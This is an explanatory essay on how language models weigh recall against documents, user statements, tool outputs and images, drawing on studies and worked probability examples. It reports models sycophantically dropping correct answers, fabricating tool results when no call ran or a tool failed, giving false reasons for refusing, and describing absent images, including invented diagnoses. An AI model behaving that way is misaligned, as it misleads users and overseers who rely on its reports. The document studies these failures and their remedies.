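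Part of this competition takes place in attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes scoring every head in a model by how much it contributed to each of the two answers. It calls the top 5 per cent for the recalled answer "memory heads" and the top 5 per cent for the prompt's answer "context heads". The two groups carried different information to the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its next word, and the conflict arose where the model combined that information.

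In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict. A developer who wants a model to follow a document over its memory may therefore not be able to steer it reliably by adjusting a single head. Fouilhé and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if they were the model's final ones. In every family of models they tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This fits the evidence from Meng and colleagues that much of the recall happens earlier, in the middle layers.

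The researchers designed these experiments to find which answer wins and where. The experiments don't show whether any component estimates how reliable the passage is.

### Weighing one document

Suppose a model's recall gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the bridge opened in 1931, and the search returns a local history page that says 1933. Pages like this sometimes copy mistakes, or confuse the year a bridge opened with the year its builders finished it. Say that a page contradicting the claim would appear with probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. Writing H for the claim and D for the page, Bayes' rule gives:

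P(H | D) / P(not-H | D) = 0.9 / 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 2/3, so the claim is still more likely true than false. The page should make the model less confident in 1931, but not make it switch to 1933. A good reply would give 1931 and mention that a local history page disagrees. Under a scoring rule that gives 75 per cent credit for abstaining, the model should abstain.

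How much a contradiction changes a model's confidence in a recalled claim depends on the source of the contradiction. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Source that contradicts 1931 | Chance of the contradiction if 1931 is right | Chance if 1931 is wrong | Probability of 1931 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comment | 0.5 | 0.6 | 88% |
| Local history page | 0.2 | 0.9 | 67% |
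| Edited encyclopedia | 0.05 | 0.9 | 33% |
| The bridge authority's own records | 0.01 | 0.9 | 9% |

A model would get the first two rows wrong if it always followed the document, and the last two wrong if it always trusted its recall. The strength of recall matters just as much. If the model had given 1931 a probability of only 60 per cent, reading the local history page would have lowered that to 25 per cent.

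These numbers are hard to obtain in practice. The starting 0.9 is useful only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The 0.2 depends on the search as well as the page, since someone who searches for "bridge did not open in 1931" will more often find pages that dispute the date, whether or not it is right. As with training text, a dishonest page can also copy the signs of a good source, such as a publisher's name.

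### What models do when a document disagrees

Wu and colleagues measured how models handle conflicts between a document and their own prior answers, using 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, news and Olympic records. They asked each question without a document and then with one, sometimes after changing the answer in the text. For one drug with a correct maximum daily dose of 30 milligrams, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, answered 20 without a document. It changed its answer to match the document when the document gave 30 or 45, but kept 20 when the document gave 3 or 300.

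When only the document was right, the six models followed it between 79 and 90 per cent of the time. They did much worse when only their recall was right. Claude Opus, the best of them, kept its correct answer in 59 per cent of these cases and adopted the document's error in 31 per cent. GPT-4o kept its answer in 33 per cent and adopted the error in 61 per cent. Models followed a document more often when they were less confident in their recalled answer, and less often when the document's answer was further from the truth. Both tendencies are consistent with Bayes' rule, but they give little protection against a plausible error such as 45 milligrams.

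A model with no reason to expect tampering could weigh its evidence well and still follow wrong documents at these high rates. The altered text came from a medical reference, the Associated Press and Wikipedia, which people have good reason to trust. For four of the six subjects, each question had ten altered versions and only one accurate one, so a model that trusted the documents could score badly.

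*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier studies that had seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answers about 47 per cent of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models adopted the document's answer about 96 per cent of the time. Longpre and colleagues had swapped a name in an existing passage, leaving other details that still fitted the original, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. A document's internal consistency is some evidence that a person took care over it, but weaker evidence now that a language model can write a consistent false passage in seconds.

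Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about who directed, wrote or otherwise created a work. The "document" was a single unsourced sentence giving a randomly chosen wrong answer. In one condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had already answered, and the next message said that a new source disagreed. In a third, on 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

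| Model | Sentence and question only | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

This preprint by one researcher covers a narrow range of questions, but the effect of the instruction is too large to dismiss. When the prompt instead told the models to use only the document, all five did so virtually every time. Claude and GPT-5.5 could therefore recall many of the correct answers that they abandoned in the first condition. They may have treated the bare sentence as a passage to report on. A user may want to know when a bridge actually opened, or only what date a page gives, in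 which case "1933" is the right answer even if the page is wrong. Starting the reply with "According to this page" makes clear which question it answers.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that details with no bearing on the truth can also affect whether a model relies on the prompt or on recall. They ran prompts like the one about Poland on 31 open models. Rewording the question while keeping the same false statement could change how often a model relied on recall by 80 or 95 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). Larger models tended to rely more on recall. Models also tended to do so when asked about frequently mentioned countries, though this second pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 and disappeared in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Further training of the base models shifted Ministral's "Instruct" models 21 points towards recall and Qwen3 models 13 points towards the prompt. Some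 of the apparent reliance on the prompt occurred because models had no answer to recall, as the smaller ones could not say who wrote any of the books in the test.

A current document is most useful for facts that change, such as who holds an office. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to adopt a document's answer on these facts, and that whether a fact changes predicts this resistance better than its popularity does. The paper's hypothesis is that changing facts leave contradictory versions in the training text, which can make a model's answers unstable even before a document is added to the prompt. If the result holds generally, retrieval is least effective for changing facts, even though they are the ones that most require a current source.

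### Irrelevant text and missing evidence

A passage that has nothing to do with the question should not change how likely a claim is to be true, because the passage is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false. Yet irrelevant passages often change models' answers. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, led six models to disregard answers they had learned in training in more than 60 per cent of cases. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, an older model, this raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29 to 93 per cent. In some Ministral models, a similar paragraph lowered the share by up to 39 percentage points.

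Irrelevant text can also make good evidence harder to use. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models claims and the evidence needed to check them, and surrounded the evidence with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The prompts ran from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy usually fell as the prompts grew longer, although the two Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. Evidence near the beginning or end of the prompt helped more than evidence in the middle.

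A model can lose much of its accuracy when the evidence appears deep in a long prompt. Without any evidence, Llama-3.1-70B correctly judged 83 per cent of a set of claims about climate. It judged 84 per cent correctly when it received only the claim and the evidence, but 44 per cent when the same evidence appeared four-fifths of the way through a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B was much steadier, and its average accuracy was higher with evidence than without it, wherever the evidence appeared. A developer can put the best passages at the start or end of the context, but only after someone has decided which ones are best.

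The documents often do not answer the question. A search for a bridge's opening date may return pages about its architect, its toll and a different bridge with the same name. Evidence is sufficient when a careful reader could use it to answer the question with the confidence the user needs, and these pages don't meet that standard. The model can answer that the pages don't give the date. It can also offer a date from recall if it labels the date as not coming from the pages. The worst responses are to present the recalled date as if the pages supported it or to give the other bridge's date.

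Researchers built a test called FaithEval partly to measure this. *aiXamine* (2025) describes it as 4,992 questions with passages that lack the answer, contradict each other or state something false. The expected reply is "unknown" when the answer is missing, "conflict" when the passages contradict each other, and whatever the passage states when it is false. This last standard rewards a model for repeating a passage even when there is good reason to doubt it, as does the strict definition of grounding, which counts only authorised documents as evidence.

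### Training a model to recall less

Recall often interferes with a model's use of documents, and one solution is to give the model less to recall. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used software to replace the names in training text with placeholders, so that "Barack Obama was born in" became something like "PERSON74 was born in". They kept dates and numbers. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but not across documents, so a model can learn how sentences about birthplaces work without learning where anyone was born. For each such model, the researchers also trained an ordinary one with the same design and underlying text.

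In one test, the models could search Wikipedia or answer directly. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the share of unsupported answers was 13.2 per cent for the model trained without names and 21.5 per cent for the ordinary model, and accuracy was 44.9 per cent against 38.2. The model trained without names also searched more often, for 56 per cent of questions against 41, which may account for part of the improvement. But it was also more accurate when software retrieved passages for every question, at 44.9 per cent against 35.7, and it abstained on 19 per cent of questions against 11. Both models did much worse when the search failed to return the passage containing the answer, though the model trained without names lost somewhat less. Its score fell from 89.4 to 62.7, and the ordinary model's fell from 86.1 to 54.3.

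The model can recall almost nothing about named people and places. On a test of facts without documents, accuracy fell from 27.3 to 2.1 per cent. The system works best when software replaces names in every question and document and restores them in the answer. That software missed an estimated 10 to 13 per cent of names in the training text, and it generally treats "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" as two people. The researchers trained small models on at most 20 billion tokens of text, whereas Qwen3's developers report using 36 trillion. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the benefits would hold at that scale.

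The arithmetic above implies another drawback. A model that recalls nothing about the bridge can't check a page with the wrong date, so its answer depends on the page alone. Cohen and colleagues tested their models with irrelevant or misleading sentences added to the evidence, and the model trained without names scored 82.6, against 78.5 for the ordinary one. That shows better resistance to distraction, but not what happens when the whole document is wrong and only recall could reveal the error.

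A milder version of the method may be a better compromise. After further training on text without names, an ordinary model's average score rose from 43.1 to 46.8 on questions with documents and fell only from 34.1 to 28.5 on questions without them.

### What a user's word is worth

A user who writes "The bridge opened in 1933" is giving testimony, and its weight depends on how the user could know. People are usually the best source on their own symptoms, appointments and families, but they may only half-remember the opening date of a bridge. "I believe the bridge opened in 1933" is excellent evidence of what the user believes, but it is usually weaker evidence about the bridge than the plain statement, since people often add "I believe" when they are unsure. If the user copies out the words on a plaque, the claim also rests on the plaque, although the model cannot tell whether the copy is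 complete. "I know" sounds stronger than any of these because nobody can know something false, but it does not guarantee the date, since a mistaken user can write it just as easily.

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models distinguish a plain statement from the same statement after "I know that" or "I believe that". In one kind of question, the speaker states a belief and the model has to say whether the speaker holds it. If a user writes "I believe the bridge opened in 1933" and then asks "Do I believe the bridge opened in 1933?", the correct answer is yes, even if the bridge opened in another year.

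The latest version of the study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025 and covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards judged both true and false plain statements correctly about 91 per cent of the time. But they were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For other people's beliefs, as in "Mary believes that", the drop was 1.6 per cent. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that the newer models were 95 per cent accurate on other people's false beliefs and 62.6 per cent accurate on the user's own.

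The models tended to correct the fact instead of answering the question about the belief. They handled Mary's false beliefs well, so they can evidently separate a belief from a fact in at least some sentences. The difference probably arises because developers train chatbots to be helpful, and a user who states a false belief usually benefits from a correction. The error could still matter to a psychiatrist who needs an accurate record of what a patient believes. Most of today's leading models are newer than the study, so its percentages may not apply to them.

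The choice of verb can also affect how models represent what people believe. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports tests of 41 open models on stories in which a character may or may not know where something is. About a third of the models were sensitive to what the story implied the character knew. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after an indirect cue such as "John looks in the". This suggests that models can learn from ordinary text that "thinks" often hints at a mistaken belief, without evidence about the particular case.

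A user may also repeat an objection. Suppose the model again starts at 9 to 1 in favour of 1931, and that users dispute a correct date 10 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 40 per cent of the time. One objection lowers the odds to 9 × 0.1/0.4 = 2.25, a probability of about 69 per cent. If the user objects twice more and the model treats each repetition as new evidence, the odds fall to 0.14, and the model ends up 88 per cent confident that its original answer was wrong. But people who are mistaken repeat themselves about as readily as people who are right, so repetition should hardly move the odds unless the user adds evidence, such as a plaque or a newspaper report from 1933, which should move them a good deal.

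Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users beyond what the evidence supports. Training on human ratings can encourage it if raters prefer replies that agree with them. The five models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment often changed their answers on weak evidence. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to questions about well-known subjects 71 per cent of the time after a message saying that a new source disagreed, followed by one false sentence. In a simpler version, a single message restated the model's answer and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 98 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 93 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick was more discriminating, giving up 57 per cent of its correct answers and 83 per cent of its wrong ones.

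These results do not measure the effect of insistence alone, because the longer version mentioned an unnamed source and neither version had the user simply repeat a claim. The new answer was also false every time. A fuller test would include users who are right and vary the support they offer, from a bare "you're wrong" to a copy of the plaque, to see whether models change their answers more often when the evidence is better.

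## Claims that rest on tool results and images

A tool result or an image can give a language model a fact that nobody has written about yet. For example, a traffic sensor can count the vehicles crossing a bridge right now, and a photograph can show whether the barrier is down. A retrieved document can also be newer than the training text, but somebody had to notice the fact and write it up. Sensor readings and photographs are therefore the closest thing a model has to observation, whether or not they count as basic evidence in the foundationalist's sense. But a model can report a reading that no sensor sent or describe a photograph that nobody attached, often in the same words it would use for a real one.

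### From call to claim

Suppose a commuter asks a chatbot whether the Mill Street bridge is open, and the chatbot has access to a live traffic service. The model has to decide to use the service instead of answering from memory, then write a call to it. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result, which the model has to interpret before writing a claim. Any of these steps can fail while the others work normally.

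| Step | Possible failure | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | The model answers from recall | "Open" reflects old text about the bridge |
| Writing the call | The model names a Mill Street bridge in another city | The reply is accurate about the wrong bridge |
| Running the call | The program never sends the call | No result exists, so any reading in the reply is a fabrication |
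| Returning the result | The service returns yesterday's record marked as current | The reply is a day out of date |
| Interpreting the result | The sensor is off, and the model takes "vehicles: 0" to mean that the bridge is closed | The reply reports a closure that nobody observed |
| Writing the claim | The model writes "open all day" from a record of the last two minutes | The reply goes further than the record |

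Finding the step that failed requires a record of every step. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to keep such records, recommends linking the sources of a call's arguments, the tool's output and every later use of that output in a single chain. A log entry showing that the call succeeded is not enough, because a call can run without error even when its arguments specify the wrong bridge.

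Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much one wrong argument in a tool call increases errors. The models answered questions with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, so a program could compute the correct result and compare it with the reply. In some runs, software intercepted the model's first call and changed one argument to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, this raised the error rate from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. Among pairs where the calls in the altered run executed without errors, it rose from 26.3 to 71.0 per cent.

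The change turned 286 correct replies into wrong ones. In 157 of these cases the model never repeated the call with the right argument, although it had written the right argument itself in 152 of them. For example, it called the tool for the weather in London, received the weather in Manchester and continued without correcting the call. Checking the argument's format doesn't catch this error, because Manchester is also a valid city. A program could catch it by comparing the executed call with the user's question.

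Readers who see only the reply will struggle to notice any of this. When Gurram had three language models judge the same pairs, they detected an increase in errors of only 2.5 percentage points. They compared each reply with a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't contain the temperature. Three human annotators labelled 100 replies using these descriptions, and the majority also accepted eight in which the model had run no tool and had made up a plausible result.

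### Using code to correct a model

Running code is the clearest example of how a tool can correct a model. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in trials by Kalai and colleagues, but a model with access to a Python interpreter can write `"DEEPSEEK".count("D")`. The interpreter checks each character and returns 1, regardless of the model's own count.

How far the model should revise its answer depends on how likely the program is to be wrong. Suppose the model, from recall alone, gives the answer 1 a probability of 10 per cent, and that a program it writes for this sort of question prints 1 in 98 per cent of cases where 1 is correct and in 1 per cent of cases where it isn't. If the program prints 1, the odds that 1 is correct rise from 1:9 to 98:9, or about 11 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. The interpreter hardly ever miscounts, so nearly all of the remaining doubt is about whether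 the program answers the user's question.

A tool result can be seriously wrong even when the program runs without an error. If a user asks how many times the letter D appears in "DeepSeek" and the model writes `"DeepSeek".count("d")`, Python returns 0 because it treats capital and small letters as different characters. Running the same code again would return 0 again. A second program that prints each letter on its own line would help more, because it is prone to different errors and its output would show the capital D.

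Running code also doesn't make the facts a model types into it more reliable. If someone asks how old a bridge is, the model might write a program that subtracts 1931 from 2026 and prints 95. The subtraction is correct, but the model recalled the opening year, so the claim that the bridge is 95 years old is no better supported than that year. A reader who sees that the chatbot ran code may easily trust the whole claim, though the code supports only the arithmetic. The claim would be better supported if the program had read the year from the bridge authority's database.

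When a program crashes, the interpreter returns an error message, often with the line where the fault occurred. The model then has evidence that it doesn't yet have an answer, and can fix the program and try again. Many other tools fail without returning an error message.

### Results from calls that never ran

Gurram also counted how often models reported a tool's result when no tool had run. The study covered thirteen models, nine proprietary and four with published weights, with 50 or 200 runs each. These were the runs in which software was set to change the model's first tool call, so it had no effect if the model made no call. A reply counted as fabricated if the model had received no tool output and still stated a result or claimed to have done something, such as booking an appointment. Refusals and statements of intent did not count.

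The fabrication rate was 0.0 per cent for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5 per cent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower bounds, because the rule used to count fabrications missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge identified. By the judge's count, the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 65.5 per cent.

The software around the models was part of the cause. It prompted each model to write its reasoning, then a line with a tool call, and, after receiving the result, a line marked as the final answer. Developers can make such software pause the model after a call until the tool has run, but this software did not. A model could therefore write the call and the final answer together, and when the software detected a final answer, it ended the run without sending the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs in which no tool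 call was sent.

One might expect this from a system trained to predict text. In written records of tool use, a result and a conclusion normally follow the call, so if nothing interrupts the model, it can continue with a likely result and conclusion. With a different interface, where the model sends calls through a dedicated channel, Qwen2.5-14B used tools in 93.5 per cent of runs, compared with 61 per cent here. Stopping the model after each call, or rejecting any final answer that follows a call the software hasn't run, would remove much of the problem.

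The models still differed a great deal within the same faulty software. GPT-4o ran a tool in all 50 of its runs, and GPT-4.1-nano fabricated a result in one of its 200 runs. The percentages therefore describe a model combined with its software, and they can't rank models in general. The thirteen models are also older than today's leading ones. The fabrications don't seem to have happened because the tools were simulated. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, which used a looser definition of fabrication, the rate was 13.8 per cent with simulated tools and 11.6 per cent with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter.

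Fabrication can also make a model look careful. In an earlier version of Gurram's analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95 per cent of the wrong arguments, but only because it was hardly running any tools and so never received them.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

A tool can also run and fail to provide the value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 1,024 items. Each item requires an exact value from a fictional company or hospital system, such as a bank balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin level. The model has to call the tool, but the result is always unusable, and calling again returns the same thing. Since the accounts and patients don't exist, the model can't answer from memory.

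Sethi and colleagues sorted replies into four kinds. Suppose the tool returns "#Zx!!" where the balance should be. An honest report states that the service returned an unreadable value. An unfaithful refusal gives a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances", when the tool exists to do that. A hedged reply passes on a value with a warning. A fabrication states a value without a warning, either by inventing a balance of $4,182.30 or by giving "#Zx!!" as the balance. The researchers call unfaithful refusals and fabrications "dishonest", a term that describes the reply and assumes no motive.

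The main analysis used 688 of the items. The other 336 asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a model could truthfully have refused on those grounds. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model from 2025. When a prompt like those that companies use told it to base its answer on the value from the tool, 14.10 per cent of its replies were dishonest, almost all of them fabrications. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed.

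| What the tool returned | Status in the result | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the field the question needs | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
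| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

A status of "ok" is evidence that a tool call worked, but in these tests it was misleading, because the returned data contained signs that the call had failed. The model did worst when something else filled the place where the value should have been. The overall fabrication rate of 14.10 per cent depends on the mix of failures tested, since two of the eight kinds came with an error status. The average for the six silent kinds is 18.8 per cent. Neither rate measures how often a deployed chatbot fabricates, because that depends on how often its tools fail and in which way.

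The fabrications also differ in how much harm they would do. A customer who reads "Your balance is #Zx!!" will realise something has gone wrong, but one who reads "$4,182.30" will not. The fabrication rate counts both kinds of reply. A language model from the same family as the main model assigned the labels, and one annotator checked its labels on 30 replies.

In three other models, all small or with published weights, the instruction to rely on the tool's value also increased fabrication. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building such systems and found no instructions for what the model should do if a tool failed. With the prompt from one of these frameworks, CrewAI, 24.67 per cent of replies were dishonest, though the procedure was slightly different.

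One addition to the prompt cut dishonest replies from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent. It listed the kinds of result that count as a failed retrieval and required the model to write the retrieval status, "OK" or "FAILED", on a line before its answer. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. Instructions to check the result that didn't include the status line were less effective, leaving the rate at 4.51 or 6.54 per cent. The researchers conclude that a model needs a named alternative to answering. Adding the same text to CrewAI's prompt cut its rate from 28.29 to 6.09 per cent in a test on half of the subject areas.

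Every result in the experiment was unusable, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have had a perfect score. A fair test would include good results and count how often the model rejects them. The remedy also relies on the model to detect a failure that the tool's own software could report. A program between the tool and the model could check for empty, garbled or redacted values and change the status to "error". The zeros in the table suggest that the model would then usually report the failure correctly without further help.

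### A source for every number

A plausible guess does the most harm when it is a number, so some developers apply a strict rule that a model may state a number only if an identifiable tool call produced it. *PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) builds this rule into a set of tools for planning where and how to insert a gene into the human genome. Each tool returns a value with its origin, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it applies. If a request falls outside those conditions, the tool returns an explicit "known-unknown" instead of a number.

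To test what happens without the rule, the researchers gave three models 40 planning goals. Each goal needed six quantities that only a calculation could supply, such as the expected number of unintended insertion sites, for a total of 240 quantities per model. With no tools and an ordinary prompt, the models fabricated 97.1 to 100 per cent of them. With a prompt that warned against making up numbers, two models fabricated none and the third, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, fabricated five.

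That is a large improvement from a prompt alone, but Ali and colleagues still consider it too weak a guarantee, because zero in 240 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6 per cent and a developer would have to retest the prompt on every new model. With the tools, none of the three models fabricated anything. However, the two larger models obtained only 81 and 84 per cent of the quantities, and the small one obtained 27 per cent, since the rule stopped it from inventing numbers but did not make it better at finding them.

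A number can be fully traceable to its source and still be inaccurate. One of the tools predicts how strongly an inserted gene will be expressed. With detailed data about each site, its predictions correlated at 0.571 with measurements from chromosomes that its developers had held back. With the coarser data that the service uses by default, the correlation was about 0.16, which is nearly useless. The tool marks these predictions as unvalidated, but a model could omit that warning from its reply and still comply with a rule that only requires a tool call.

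The rule also needs to define when a call has produced a number. The simplest test is to search the tool results for the same digits, but it works badly. Gurram tried a program that withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. In one set of runs it withheld 62 answers, and only 24 per cent of those were wrong, compared with 56 per cent of the model's answers overall. The program was partly reacting to list numbering and parts of dates.

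A number can also match its source when the claim is false. If a company's report gives sales of 420 million for 2024, a model that writes "sales reached 420 million in 2025" has copied a real number and attached it to the wrong year. *NumTrace* (2026) describes a more thorough record for financial reports. The record stores exactly where each number appears and which company, quantity, period and unit it refers to there. It separately stores what the number refers to in the model's claim. For a number that the model calculated, the record contains the formula and where each input appears.

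The same record would work for the bridge. Suppose a chatbot writes "traffic is 20 per cent lighter than usual". That figure is calculated from two tool results, 1,200 vehicles an hour for this morning and an average of 1,500, using the formula 1 − 1,200/1,500 = 0.2. A program can repeat the calculation and confirm that both inputs are for the same bridge and direction. It may also find that the average covers weekdays and today is Sunday, which would make the comparison wrong even though the numbers are correct.

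For replies in words, *TRACER* (2026) links each sentence to the tool result behind it and labels the link as a quotation, a compression or an inference. The label is useful because an inference needs closer checking than a quotation. The test data came from a language model that was given the finished question, the tool results and the correct answer, and then wrote a response with links. Links made this way can show that evidence for a sentence exists, but they show little about how a model would have arrived at the sentence.

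A rule this strict suits gene therapy or accounting better than ordinary conversation. A chatbot that had to call a tool before stating that a week has seven days would be slower and no more reliable. A correct number recalled from memory counts as a fabrication under this rule, as it does under the strict definition of grounding that admits only authorised documents.

### Describing images that aren't there

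In many systems, a vision encoder divides an image into patches and turns them into vectors. These join the word vectors in the model's context, and the model predicts text from the whole sequence. If the image is missing, the model still predicts text from the shorter sequence.

In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without the images. The questions covered 20 categories, including medicine, science and everyday scenes. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all among the leading models of late 2025. On average, the models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60 per cent of the time. With extra instructions of the kind that testers commonly add, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

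The researchers call this form of fabrication a mirage. The models gave number plates, expiry dates and medical findings. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing scan, heart trace or skin photograph, it reported illnesses, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal results. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis that wasn't based on any image.

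#### What the benchmarks measured

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models the questions from six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5 per cent of questions correctly with the images and 43.8 per cent without them, so it kept 71 per cent of its accuracy.

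Some of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from lucky guesses. MicroVQA has five options per question, so random guessing would get about 20 per cent right. GPT-5.1 kept 57 per cent of its accuracy above that level without the images. On a test with yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75 per cent with images would keep two thirds of its score by guessing at random. The published percentages therefore exaggerate how much the models could work out without the images, but a good deal of the accuracy remains after correcting for chance.

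Questions about images can give away enough for a model to answer them without seeing the images. Researchers trained a very small text-only model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On the test's private questions, it did better than every leading model with access to the X-rays, and better than radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

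This model had learned from more than half a million examples how the test's questions are written, which options tend to be correct and which conditions are common, so its score doesn't show that it can read X-rays. The leading models and the radiologists had not had the same practice. The result is strong evidence against the test as a measure of vision, and it shows that a model can score highly without using images at all.

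Test designers often look for questions that can be answered without their images by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. On all three tests that the researchers compared, GPT-5.1 did worse under this instruction than when it received the same questions with no mention of the missing image. A question that a model fails to guess may therefore still be answerable without its image, so this method misses some of the faulty questions. The researchers infer that a model behaving as if it had an image may draw on patterns in the wording that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses, but the instruction to guess may also have changed the replies in other ways.

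The B-Clean method removes every question from a test that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed between 74 and 77 per cent of the questions in each of three tests. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 61.5 per cent on the full MicroVQA test and 15.4 per cent on the remaining questions.

That fall is less serious than it looks. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean discards many sound questions by chance. It also keeps questions whose wording points models towards a wrong answer, which may be why 15.4 per cent is below the score expected from random guessing. The researchers warn against treating these scores as absolute measures and use them only to compare the models that took part.

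#### What the models do with images

The same data contain good evidence that models do use images, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that they never do. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, 428 questions remained after the cleaning. None of the three models had answered any of these correctly without the image. With it, they answered between 67 and 73 per cent correctly, far more than luck could explain.

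The study undermines the use of a description as proof that the model used an image. A reply that mentions "a dark shadow in the lower left lung" reads the same whether or not the model received a scan, and so does the step-by-step reasoning before it. To learn whether an image affected the answer, one has to remove or replace it and see whether the answer changes. The same causal test applies to any other evidence in the context.

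Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked inside two models with published weights for signs that a reply did not depend on the image. They labelled a reply as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. Simple classifiers using the models' internal states could partly separate these replies from others. For one model's replies to radiology questions, the classifier was correct 97.4 per cent of the time when it could compare a matched pair, but only about 75 per cent of the time when it judged single replies.

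They suspect that some mirages come straight from the wording of the question, while others involve an internal state much like the one a real image would cause. The labels are a weak point, since a model may give the same answer with and without an X-ray either because it ignored the X-ray or because the X-ray confirmed what was already likely.

### Getting models to decline

Standard training gives a model little reason to look at an image when the question already suggests the answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put this in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Write A for the answer, Q for the question and V for the image. The best model that ignores the image does worse in training than the best model overall by:

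H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given the image as well. Suppose that the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is no in 95 per cent of the training examples. The first term is then about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if yes and no were equally common, so the image can provide at most 0.29 bits of information about the answer. Every training example also includes a suitable image, so the model is never trained on cases where it should point out that the image is missing.

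Ahmed and colleagues added those cases by training models on each question four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The correct response to the last three was to decline. Before this, they trained the models to match questions with the right images. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the mirage rate on unsuitable images fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. When the researchers instead trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse unanswerable questions about suitable images, its mirage rate rose from 45 to 77 per cent, so the improvement depended on training with the unsuitable images themselves.

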